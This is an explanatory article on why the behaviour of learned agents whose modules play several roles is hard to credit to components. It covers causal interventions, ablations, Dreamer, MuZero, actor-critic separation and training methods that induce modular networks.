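# Learned agents whose modules play several roles, and why their behaviour is hard to attribute to components

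## Why it is hard to credit behaviour to a module that has several roles

A learning agent, such as a robot arm that learns to fold shirts or a language model that writes and runs code for a user, observes its surroundings, acts on them and improves with experience. Any such agent has to predict what its actions will lead to, estimate how good the results would be, plan ahead and pick an action. Some engineers build a separate part for each job. Others train one network to do them all, which can simplify the design but makes failures hard to diagnose. If the agent does something harmful, it may have predicted the outcome wrongly, which calls for better data about the world, or misjudged what the outcome was worth, which calls for a different reward. An engineer may be unable to tell which happened, because no single job has a separate part that can be removed, swapped or read.

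### Roles, modules and mechanisms

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, has a fairly standard list of these jobs. *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) describes four components that recur across psychology, control theory, economics, neuroscience and artificial intelligence. Perception condenses observations and past actions into a summary of the current situation. The policy maps that summary to an action. The value function maps the same summary to the total reward the agent can expect from then on. When the policy and the value function are separate parts, engineers usually call them the actor and the critic. The transition model predicts which situation would follow each possible action. Many researchers call it a world model, but Sutton avoids that name because much of an agent's knowledge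 of the world is in perception.

The agent plans without a separate planning module, by simulating actions with the transition model, scoring the simulated results with the value function and shifting the policy towards the actions that score well.

Predicting, valuing, planning and acting are roles, or jobs that the agent must do. A module is a part that the designer separated in the architecture, such as a network, one of a network's output heads or a separately prompted call to a language model. Roles and modules need not correspond one to one. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) describes an agent with an "executor", an "observer" and an "adopter", but explains that these names stand for functions and that the program need not contain three separate structures. Designers of language-model agents also name modules after roles. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists a policy core,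 a memory, planners, tool routers and critics as common modules. But a label records only what the designer intended, and a call labelled "planner" may also do some of the reviewing. According to *AI Agent Systems*, role separation works best when each role has its own tools and hands over an explicit product, such as a plan or a checklist. An investigator can then at least read what one role passed to another.

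Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a mechanism, following the philosophy of science, as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. A mechanism in a trained network may occupy part of one module or span several. "Component" here means any module or mechanism to which someone might credit a behaviour.

### Where roles and modules come apart

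One module can have many roles. A clear example is *Cosmos Policy* (2026), a robot controller that researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford University built from a video generator without changing the network's architecture. They added the robot's joint positions, its next actions and a value estimate to the video sequence as extra frames, and trained the network to fill in whichever frames they withheld. The same weights learn three tasks, depending on what the network receives. If it receives only the present situation, it learns to produce an action. If it also receives the action, it learns to predict what the cameras will show next, and if it receives those images too, it learns to estimate value.

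Suppose the robot loses its grip on the slider of a plastic bag, as the researchers observed. In its plain mode, the system generates actions, future images and value together, but sends only the actions to the motors and discards the rest. Learning to make the discarded predictions still affects behaviour, because it shaped the weights that produce the actions. When the researchers trained a version without these extra targets, its average success rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. But the architecture has no separate part that an engineer could switch off to remove this effect from a particular slip.

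Behaviour is easier to attribute to components in the planning mode, where the system samples several candidate actions, predicts the result and value of each, and carries out the one with the highest predicted value. The system also uses two copies of the network, one to propose candidates and another, trained further, to evaluate them. An engineer could overwrite a value estimate and see whether the system chooses a different candidate. This would explain the choice among the candidates, but not why the network proposed them.

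There is no settled name for the case where one learned module performs several roles with no internal boundary between them. "Module conflation" is a descriptive label for it.

Several modules can also share one role. *Auxiliary Tasks Speed Up Learning PointGoal Navigation* (2020) describes an agent that has to travel to a given point. It has several "belief" modules, each of which learns from its own side task. To find out whether each module had acquired a distinct function, the designers masked them one at a time and measured a score that rewards both arriving and taking a short path. Masking most modules made little difference, and masking one slightly raised the score, but masking another cut it from 0.712 to 0.233.

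The reverse test makes it less clear that this module holds the skill. With every other module masked, the important module scored only 0.225, and the module whose removal had slightly helped still scored 0.143 by itself. The important module therefore accounts for about two thirds of the score when judged by its removal, but about one third when judged by what it does alone. Both figures are correct. The modules navigate jointly, so there is no reason to expect their separate contributions to add up, and other parts may also compensate for a missing one.

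Two better-known phenomena resemble module conflation. A shared representation is an internal summary that several roles use, such as the one perception supplies in Sutton's model. Behaviour can still be attributed cleanly to components as long as the parts that use the summary stay separate. Polysemanticity is the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition to the definition: changing the neuron's activity must affect the behaviour associated with each of those things. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Barez and colleagues treat this as an unproven hypothesis for large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give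 each feature its own.

Polysemanticity concerns what a neuron responds to, while module conflation concerns which jobs a module does, so either can occur without the other. For example, a network that only estimates value may be full of polysemantic neurons, and a network whose neurons each respond to a single thing may still use the same neurons to predict and to estimate value.

Neurons in language models pose a similar practical difficulty. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) replaced the activity of chosen neurons with an average value in an experiment on words with two meanings, such as "match". When the neurons did not distinguish the meanings, the model got worse at both equally. Edits to neurons selective for one meaning were 5.5 times more targeted. The effects were small in absolute terms, but they illustrate why nobody can remove one function from a unit that serves two.

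### What a causal attribution claims

Attributing a behaviour to a component is a causal claim. It means that the behaviour would have been different if the component's output had been different and the rest of the system had run on from there. Watching the agent does not establish this. *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021) plotted which modules of a navigating agent were active over 20 episodes. One module was always active when the agent was about to reach its goal object, and another became active at the fork at the end of a hallway, among other places. The paper interprets this as a specific assignment of roles. That may be correct, but a module that switches on near the goal might recognise the object, predict the reward or trigger the last move. It might also respond to the goal without affecting anything the agent does.

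A network can also contain information that it does not use. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from the network's internal activity. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares probing with overwriting the activity directly, in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activity corresponding to the objects, but overwriting that activity no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, overwriting it flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a remedy called amnesic probing, which deletes the information a probe has found and then measures the behaviour. The deletion must remove all of that information without damaging unrelated information, and avoiding such damage gets harder as more roles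 share the same activity.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy, set out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), generalises the distinction. The first level, association, covers what we can infer from one observation about another. The second, intervention, covers what happens if someone changes something. The third, counterfactuals, covers whether a different setting would have changed the outcome in a case that has already occurred. Evidence from a lower level cannot answer a question at a higher one.

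In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the hierarchy to a language model that refuses some requests. Let h be the activity of one layer and y be refusal. The layer correlates with refusal if p(y | h) differs from p(y), which could happen merely because an earlier layer affects both. An intervention sets h to a chosen value h′ and compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with p(y), where "do" means that the experimenter fixed the value. Fixing h removes the earlier layer's influence on it, so any remaining difference must come from h. Even then, Joshi and colleagues conclude only that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, not that the layer is the model's only refusal mechanism.

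An ablation removes a component's signal by replacing it with zero, an average or a value from another input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a neuron's activity on a different input instead of zero, because zero can lie outside the neuron's normal range, and performance may then drop for reasons unrelated to the neuron's job.

### A refused gamble

An example shows what an intervention can settle. An agent chooses between a sure reward of 5 and a gamble. It scores the gamble by multiplying its predicted chance of success by the value it assigns to success, then takes the option with the higher score. The true chance of success is 0.8.

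| Agent | Predicted chance | Worth of success | Score of the gamble | Score once the prediction is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | none | none | 2 | undefined |

Agents 1 and 2 both decline the gamble, and an observer who sees only their choices and scores cannot tell them apart. Correcting the prediction distinguishes them. Agent 1's score rises to 8 and it switches to the gamble, so its refusal depended on the misprediction. Agent 2 already predicts correctly and still declines. No prediction could make it gamble, because even certain success would score only 2.5.

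Agent 1's refusal to gamble also depended on the worth it gave to success, because it would have gambled if that worth had been more than 25. We blame the prediction because 0.2 differs from the known true value, whereas nothing in the example makes 10 the wrong worth. An attribution therefore has to state which value the component had and which value it should be compared with.

Agent 3 learned only the product and stores neither factor. Its score of 2 could be 0.2 times 10, 0.8 times 2.5, or 0.5 times 4. An engineer can make the agent gamble by overwriting the score, but that shows only that the score drives the choice. Agent 3 has no separate prediction to correct, so the question of which part caused the refusal does not apply to it. From a refusal alone, the engineer of a trained network cannot tell which of the three agents the network resembles.

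Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents differ in this way. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes a commuter who buys coffee on the way to work. One route has length 4 and passes a café with 3-star coffee. If distance counts 1.5 times as much as coffee, the route's value is (−1.5 × 4) + 3 = −3. A model-free agent of the simplest kind stores only the −3, while a model-based agent stores the distances and ratings. As long as the preferences stay fixed, both take the same route. If food comes to matter as much as coffee one day, and the café's food has 5 stars, the model-based agent can immediately recompute the value as (−1.5 × 4) + 3 + 5 = 2, whereas the model-free agent has to learn it again.

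Psychologists change the value of an outcome to test whether behaviour is goal-directed or habitual. Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, taught volunteers to pick symbols that led to chocolate milk or tomato juice. They then fed each volunteer chocolate pudding or tomato soup until the person refused more, and had them choose again without delivering either drink. Someone who considers the outcome when choosing now picks the symbol for the unwanted drink less often, while someone acting from habit keeps picking it as before. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports that mice showed the goal-directed pattern after limited training, pressing a lever less for a flavour they had just eaten their fill of.

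Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth and needs no access to the agent's internals. It can reveal that a chooser like agent 3 ignores the outcome's current worth, but if a chooser passes the test, it does not show which part holds the worth. Sutton remarks that perception and policy remain "generally identifiable" as functions even when engineers treat them together, as in end-to-end learning. Identifying a function in this sense does not show which part performs it.

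Researchers have responded to this difficulty in four ways. Some build the agent from separate modules, so that its predictions and its values are separate signals that an engineer can overwrite. Others train a network under conditions that push it to divide into parts. A third group leaves the agent undivided and searches for mechanisms in its activity or weights after training. A fourth group denies that there is a unique division to find, arguing that different divisions can fit the same evidence equally well.

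## The case for building an agent from separate modules

Engineers who favour separate modules argue that separation lets them test claims about what caused an agent's choice. The refused gamble was easy to diagnose when the agent kept its prediction apart from its values. With separate modules, the same test can be applied to a whole trained network instead of a single number. An engineer can swap in a more accurate world model, leave the planner unchanged and run the agent again. If the agent then chooses differently, the old world model's predictions were a cause of the old choice.

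The test depends on an interface, a fixed set of quantities that one module passes to another. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) uses a very narrow one. In actor-critic training, the critic often affects the actor only through a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward so that the actor learns from how much better than expected an action turned out. The paper compares training one actor for several environments with no baseline, with one baseline averaged over the environments, and with a separate baseline for each. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in learning comes from the baseline.

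Agents with an explicit world model have wider interfaces, and only some substitutions work in them.

### What an engineer can replace in Dreamer

Dreamer is a reinforcement-learning agent with three networks: a world model, a critic and an actor. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, DreamerV3. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on agile drone flight, still presents it as a representative world-model agent.

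In Dreamer, an encoder turns each observation into a compact code, and a sequence model keeps a memory of past codes and actions. From the code and memory, which together form the model state, the world model predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue, and reconstructs the observation. Another predictor predicts the next code from the memory alone, so the world model can simulate the results of actions without new observations. The actor learns from these simulated sequences, which last up to 16 steps. The critic estimates the total reward to expect from each simulated state, and training makes an action more likely if its return exceeded that estimate.

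Each network has its own loss, so an engineer can hold one fixed and train the others differently. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Through Guided Search* (2024) froze a trained DreamerV3 world model and trained several kinds of actor and critic on its predictions, some with tree search and some without. Differences between those agents cannot come from differences in the world model.

In a finished Dreamer agent, fewer modules can be tested by replacing their outputs. The agent samples its actions from the actor without lookahead, so overwriting the critic's estimate or the predicted reward would not change the action. A bad estimate from the critic may still have caused the actor to learn bad behaviour during training. To find out, the engineer would have to retrain the actor with a corrected critic.

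The engineer also cannot simply replace the whole world model. It produces both the code and the memory that the actor takes as input, so this one network handles perception as well as prediction. A world model from a different training run would give the actor codes that it was not trained on.

Accurate modules can also have little effect on what an agent does. In *Interpretable by Design*, Zakershahrak (2025) built an agent for small grid worlds with a shared encoder and separate output heads for different questions, such as which squares the agent can reach within a given number of steps. When the agent was trained only on questions, its reachability answers had an overlap of 0.99 with the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its average return was 0.31. When it was trained only on control, the return was 0.89 and the overlap was 0.72. The policy head does not take the reachability answer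 as an input, so an engineer could correct that answer without changing the agent's next move.

### What an engineer can replace in MuZero

MuZero, by contrast, plans when it chooses an action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) divides it into three learned functions and a search procedure. The representation function turns observations into a hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function computes action probabilities and a value from any hidden state.

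Monte Carlo tree search uses these functions to build a tree of imagined action sequences. Each simulation follows promising branches to an action it has not yet explored, adds the resulting state and passes its estimated value back up the branch. The learned probabilities steer the search towards likely actions, and the value estimates towards good ones. The agent then favours the actions that the search visited most often.

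Programmers write the search procedure by hand, so they can change it without touching the learned functions. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) used this to separate the ways search helps. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Atari games and simulated robots, and scaled the scores so that an untrained policy scored 0% and full MuZero scored 100%.

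| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| To compute targets for learning | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

At the median, using deep search only for learning targets adds about 22 points, and using it only to choose training actions adds 20. Using it for both adds about 44, close to the sum of the separate gains. The gains are less additive in individual tasks. In Hero and Minipacman, the agent did best when it used deep search only to choose actions during training.

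Most of these comparisons involve agents with different training histories, so they explain how search made MuZero good at its tasks, but not why a particular trained agent made a particular move. The relevant comparison for that is between an agent that learned with search and the same agent with search switched off. Hamrick and colleagues found that search added only 7.4 percentage points on average in this comparison, although it remained important in Go and in swinging up a double pendulum.

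They also replaced the learned dynamics in trained agents with the real simulator, which raised performance by a median of only about 2 percentage points. Prediction errors therefore apparently did little harm to these agents' performance, given the values and policies they had. With the largest search, the simulator more than doubled the score in Ms. Pacman. But it also gave the agent information that the player cannot see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. Because it passed more through the interface than the learned model could have, better prediction cannot explain the whole gain.

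A weaker test of the same question compares MuZero with its predecessor, AlphaZero, which plans with the true rules of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that search in Go worked as well with MuZero's learned model as with AlphaZero's perfect one, even with ten seconds of thinking time instead of the roughly 0.1 seconds used in training. But the two agents have different weights throughout, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

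In MuZero, one loss trains all the learned functions together, so some parts cannot be replaced on their own. An engineer can overwrite the value estimate of an imagined position and see whether the search chooses another move. But changing the hidden state can alter the predicted reward, the action probabilities and the value all at once. Training also doesn't require the hidden state to describe the board or screen, so the engineer has no correct version to substitute.

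Schrittwieser and colleagues chose joint training because they thought that separating representation, model learning and planning prevents the agent from adapting its model for planning, and that the model's errors may then compound. MuZero beat the best earlier model-based agent in every Atari game on which they compared the two. This supports their approach, although the two agents also differed in other ways.

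Making the internal state more readable need not make an agent perform much worse, though. Dreamer learns to reconstruct its observations, and Hafner and colleagues report that it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. When Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations too, its model became slightly more accurate and its behaviour did not change qualitatively.

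### When learning can change one part at a time

An interface can isolate a module while the agent acts, but a single training step may still change several modules together. In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) worked out when a learning algorithm can avoid this during credit assignment, the step that turns the results of past actions into changes to the agent.

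Some modular agents have a decision rule divided into one function per action, so their modules are smaller than an actor or a critic. Each function computes a "bid" for its action, and a fixed rule selects an action from the bids. A bid may be a probability or an estimated value.

Two functions are independent, in their sense, if knowing one does not help anyone write a shorter description of the other. Let δ₁, …, δ_T be the signals that change the functions after a sequence of T decisions. Let x be the record of that sequence and f the functions before the change. Credit assignment is modular if

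I(δ₁, …, δ_T | x, f) = 0,

where I is the information that the signals share beyond what x and f already reveal, ignoring a constant. Chang and colleagues prove that the functions remain independent after an update only if they started out independent and credit assignment meets this condition.

No general procedure can compute I, so the paper instead uses a check on the algorithm's causal graph, a diagram of which quantities the algorithm computes from which others. The algorithm fails the check if its update computes a further quantity that feeds into two of the signals. An engineer can do this check before training.

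Policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions, can change the scores of actions the agent didn't take. Suppose an agent uses a softmax, which turns the scores of three actions into probabilities that sum to 1, here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent takes action 1 and receives a reward of 1. The update follows the gradient of the logarithm of action 1's probability, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for action 1's score, −0.3 for action 2's and −0.2 for action 3's. The scores of actions 2 and 3 fall even though the agent learned nothing about how good they are. This happens because the softmax's denominator depends on all three scores.

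Q-learning with a table stores a separate value for each action in each situation. Suppose the stored value of action 1 is 4, and the reward plus the best value available in the next situation is 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value is 4 + 0.1 × (5 − 4) = 4.1. The update does not change the values of actions 2 and 3.

This matters to an engineer who later asks why action 2 has a low score. With the softmax, the score may be low because action 2 turned out badly or because the agent had success with action 1. In the table, the entry for action 2 changes only when the agent takes action 2 in that situation. The agent still chooses by comparing the entries, though, so a higher value for action 1 can stop it from taking action 2.

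The main types of algorithm compare as follows:

| Algorithm | Independent update signals? | Separate weights for each action? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient methods | No, because of the shared denominator | Depends on the design |
| Temporal-difference methods that look several steps ahead | No, because decisions share a sum of later estimates | Depends on the design |
| Deep Q-network (DQN) | Yes, if the decision sequence has no cycles | No |
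| Q-learning and SARSA with a table | Yes, if the decision sequence has no cycles | Yes |
| Cloned Vickrey society | Yes, if the decision sequence has no cycles | Yes |

Temporal-difference methods learn by comparing an estimate with a later one. A cycle in the sequence causes a problem because two situations then lead to the same next one, whose estimate enters both updates. Only the last two rows of the table meet both requirements. The cloned Vickrey society, an earlier algorithm by Chang and colleagues, gives every action its own bidder in an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays the second-highest bid, which encourages each bidder to bid its action's true value. Chang and colleagues knew of no other algorithm that met both requirements with neural networks, but note that an engineer could adapt existing single-step methods by giving each action its own network.

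The tests used very small tasks. In one, agents learned the sequence A, B, C and then had to change only the last action. The auction-based algorithm adapted 13.9 times more efficiently than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, even though both had learned the original task at a similar speed. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action also adapted more slowly than the auction-based algorithm, so separate weights alone do not explain the difference.

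The result was different in a test where agents learned one task, then a second, and then returned to the first. The auction-based algorithm relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as ordinary PPO, but PPO with separate networks did just as well, so separating the weights was apparently enough to produce the improvement.

Even an algorithm that meets the criterion guarantees that the functions are independent only within one update. Over many updates, each function learns from situations that the others helped to create, and Chang and colleagues accept that this makes the functions depend on one another. The criterion also applies to the functions that score individual actions, which is a finer division than most agent designs make. Dreamer, for example, has separate networks for predicting, valuing and acting, but it trains its actor with a policy gradient, so the scores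 of individual actions still change together.

### What actors and critics learn when they separate

The modules that designers most often consider merging are the actor and the critic. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues and, separately, Raileanu and Fergus reported that fully separating the two improved learning speed and performance in new environments. They attributed this mainly to the two training signals no longer interfering with each other, and to the critic being able to reuse the same data more often without overfitting. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) still describes a shared representation as typical, although its own agent uses two networks that share no weights.

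In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that actors and critics need different information. They define a representation as optimal if it lets the module that uses it reach the lowest loss possible with any representation, and has the fewest distinct states of any representation that does so.

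Their example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It accepts or rejects each part, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. The actor's optimal representation has two states, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject. The critic predicts how much reward is still to come. If each correct decision earns 1 and we ignore discounting, a perfect inspector with three parts left will earn 3, whether or not the current part is defective. The critic's optimal representation therefore tracks the number of parts left and discards their condition. An actor given only that representation could not tell good parts from bad ones, and its best option would be to reject everything.

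The incompatibility depends on defining an optimal representation as one with the fewest possible states. With up to three parts left, a shared representation with six states could record both the number of parts and the correct decision. It would serve both modules perfectly but be optimal for neither, because the actor needs only two states and the critic only three. A shared network could therefore still work well. The argument matters in practice when the network's capacity is limited or the extra information does harm.

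Extra information can do harm by helping the actor memorise its training levels. Garcin and colleagues show that the gap between an agent's average return on its training levels and on all levels is at most √(2D² × I(Z;L) / |L|). Here D limits how far returns can range, |L| is the number of training levels, and I(Z;L) measures how much information the actor's representation Z contains about which level the agent is in. Reducing that information lowers the bound, although the actual gap may be well below it. In the assembly line, the number of parts left helps to identify the level, so a critic's information can make an actor more likely to overfit.

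The main experiments used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game. Garcin and colleagues estimated how much the representations revealed about four things, and compared separate networks with a shared one. For PPO, the changes were:

| What the representation reveals | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
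| How much reward will follow | +37% | +41% |
| Which action came between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations were successive | −96% | +324% |

Most of the pattern matches the theory. The separate actor retained more information about actions and less about levels, while the critic retained more about values, levels and how situations follow one another. Two related algorithms specialised in a similar way. A PPO agent with separate networks also outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters, so network size alone does not explain the benefit. However, the training schedules also differed. The shared agent made three passes over each batch of data, whereas the separate agent made one pass for the actor and nine for the critic. Part of the improvement could come from this schedule, which a shared network cannot copy exactly.

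Modules can sometimes share a network and still train stably. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) compared separate transformers for the actor and critic with a shared one. Performance collapsed when both modules updated the shared transformer. When only the actor could update it, the shared design performed about as well as separate networks and used fewer computational resources. This prevents conflicting updates, but behaviour is still hard to attribute to one module because editing the shared transformer changes what both modules receive.

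### Separate weights with a shared history

Critics can object that separate weights do not make modules independent, because the modules still learn from the same data and from each other's outputs. One result from Garcin and colleagues supports this objection. The separate actor's representation contained 37% more information about future reward, although it was not trained to predict reward.

The critic directly affected the actor only through the actor's updates. In the softmax example, suppose the critic had predicted 0.6 before the agent received its reward of 1. The update then uses the difference, 0.4, and changes the three scores in proportion to 0.2, −0.12 and −0.08. If the critic had predicted 1.2 instead, the difference would be −0.2, and the update would make the same rewarded action less likely. If this baseline prediction depends only on the situation, its effect cancels out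 on average over the actions that the agent might have sampled, though not exactly in a limited batch of data. PPO also uses the critic's estimates of later situations to calculate how well an action turned out, and errors in those estimates need not cancel even on average.

Evidence from Garcin and colleagues suggests that the 37% rise occurred because the critic led the agent into situations where its observations contained more information about value. They also considered whether the actor had learned from the critic how to extract this information, but the actor extracted a similar share of what was available in both designs, about 90% in the separate design and 89% in the shared one. The observations contained more of it in the separate design. The critic had changed the data by changing the policy, which generally made performance worse.

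The effects of the modules were hard to add up, even though the actor and critic networks share no weights. An extra training task for the actor had almost no effect on performance by itself, and one for the critic reduced it, but using both tasks improved it sharply. Crediting each module with the effect its task had alone would therefore be wrong.

Blocking gradients does not remove this dependence. *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025) trains a world model and an actor-critic network so that training one does not directly change the other. But the world model still learns from sequences that the current policy collects, so if the policy never enters a room, the world model gets no experience of it. The optimiser-choosing agent even reintroduces some valuation by design. Its actor network has an extra output, used only during training, that estimates how much better each action is than expected.

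Replacing a module can expose this shared history. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn, performance collapsed. This happened even with the real simulator, so errors in the dynamics function could not explain the result. They suggest that the value estimates were unreliable for actions the policy rarely took, which the original search had seldom considered. The interface allowed the replacement, but the value function had learned from data selected by the old policy and search.

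The objection is weaker against tests on a finished agent. If an engineer freezes every weight, overwrites one signal and runs the agent again from the same situation, both runs have the same training history, so that history cannot explain the difference between them. Training history still matters when the overwritten signal exposes other modules to unfamiliar inputs, or when the engineer asks which module's training caused a fault. Training rival critics on one fixed recording of experience would stop them from influencing the data, but the result would apply to an agent that no longer learns from its own actions.

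## The case for training a network to form separate modules

To build separate modules, a designer must choose how to divide the network before training, and may not know which division suits the task. A compromise is to keep a single network but change how it learns, so that groups of neurons take on different jobs and an engineer can later disable one group at a time. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) argue in *Seeing is Believing* that modularity should emerge from training in this way, because building explicit modules requires prior knowledge of a problem's structure.

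Some methods penalise connections between distant neurons, and training determines which functions become separate. With gradient routing, the designer chooses which data can change which weights. Researchers in this field call the resulting groups of neurons modules even when no designer marked them out in the architecture. "Learned module" here means such a group.

### Connections and jobs

A network has structural modularity if its neurons form groups with dense or strong connections inside each group and sparse or weak ones between groups. It has functional modularity if each group does its own job somewhat independently of the rest. Attributing behaviour to components requires functional modularity, but structural modularity is easier to measure because it depends only on the weights.

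Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured how well a network's neurons divide into structural groups X₁, …, X_k by computing

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ).

W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total strength of the connections from group i to all other neurons, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the connection strengths of each neuron in the group. A lower n-cut means the groups are more cleanly divided. If two groups each have a volume of 10 and the connections between them have a total strength of 1, the n-cut is 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2.

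Uneven weights alone can produce a low n-cut, so Filan and colleagues compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Large image classifiers were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks depended on the training method. The researchers also made small networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy by adding a penalty or adjusting the starting weights.

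They suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained some networks to add two digits shown side by side and give only the last digit of the sum, and trained others on two images of the same digit. The adding networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies. That fits the hypothesis, but a clusterability score doesn't show what any cluster does.

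Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied the function of modules directly. Their network, also described in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, has two densely connected sub-networks that each receive an image of a digit. The number of connections between the two ranges from one in each direction to the maximum possible. They found that specialisation emerges only when features of the environment are meaningfully separable, and that structural modularity does not in general guarantee it.

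Sparse connections can fail to separate jobs, because a single connection may carry the one number that another group needs, such as a value estimate, and two unconnected groups may learn the same job. Agents with built-in modules have the same problem. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* points out that the design of such an architecture guarantees that the modules can be combined, but not that they will specialise.

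### Brain-inspired modular training

Brains have to pay for long connections in energy and space, and Liu and colleagues imposed a similar cost on artificial networks. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each neuron a position on a plane and minimises

prediction loss + λ Σ d|w|,

where w is the weight of a connection, d is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method adds a smaller penalty on each neuron's bias. Every so often it also swaps two neurons in the same layer, together with their connections, if this shortens the wiring. A swap leaves the network's output unchanged and helps because gradual changes to the weights can get stuck with long connections still in place.

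When a network was trained to compute two unrelated formulas, with a distance penalty that penalised longer connections more, it split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. The penalty often reduced performance only slightly. Accuracy on handwritten digits, for example, fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, penalising weights regardless of length also produces functional groups in recurrent networks, but the neurons in each group are scattered across the network. The distance penalty places them close together, so an engineer can see the groups.

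However, groups that look separate may still depend on each other. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It formed three visible branches and reached 100% accuracy. Removing any one branch cut accuracy to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the branch. If we credited each branch with the accuracy lost when it was removed, the total would be about 222 percentage points. Liu and colleagues compare the branches to voters who correct each other's errors, so the network needs their joint result.

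### Learned modules in a navigating agent

In *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) applied the distance penalty to an agent's actor. They later revised the work as *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, with more tasks and smaller networks. In both versions, they trained the agent with PPO, the policy-gradient method that Garcin and colleagues also used.

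The penalty depends on the straight-line distance between two neurons i and j in neighbouring layers,

d = √((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²),

where x is a neuron's position within its layer and y is the position of the layer. The revised version prints a plus sign between the two y terms, but the distances it states, from 1 to √2, require a minus. In the first version, each connection costs d|w|, as in brain-inspired modular training. The revised version subtracts a constant from d, set to 0.95 in the main experiments, and replaces |w| with log(|w| + 1), which presses harder on small weights than on large ones. A connection straight across to the next layer then has a distance factor of 0.05, and the longest possible connection has one of about 0.46, roughly nine times as much.

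During training, the algorithm regularly selects the ten most strongly connected neurons in each hidden layer. It tries swapping each of them with every other neuron in the layer and keeps the best swap if it lowers the total penalty. After 80% of training, it deletes weights smaller than 1% of the largest in their layer. It then switches the penalty off, and the remaining network recovers some performance.

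To find the learned modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues started from the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks. It looks for groups with more connection strength inside them than chance would produce, by maximising

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − γkᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ).

Here Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between neurons i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of neuron i's connections, and m is the total strength of all connections in the network. δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 if the two neurons are in the same group and 0 otherwise, and γ affects how large the groups are.

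The chance term assumes that any two neurons could be connected. In a layered network, connections run only between neighbouring layers, so the standard algorithm tends to split a module by layer. The revised version therefore adds a stage that uses correlations between the neurons' activity, recorded over 10,000 episodes.

Soligo and colleagues scored the resulting groups for isolation and functional alignment. Isolation is higher when the groups are less connected to one another. Alignment measures how closely the groups match those based only on correlated activity, where 1 means identical and about 0 means chance agreement. As the penalty rose from its weakest to its strongest setting, average isolation increased from 0.78 to 0.95 and average alignment from 0.24 to 0.83.

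When the researchers set the constant to 1, which leaves connections straight across unpenalised, the isolation score was high but the alignment score never exceeded 0.3. The agent's network then had well-separated groups of connections that did not match the groups of neurons active together.

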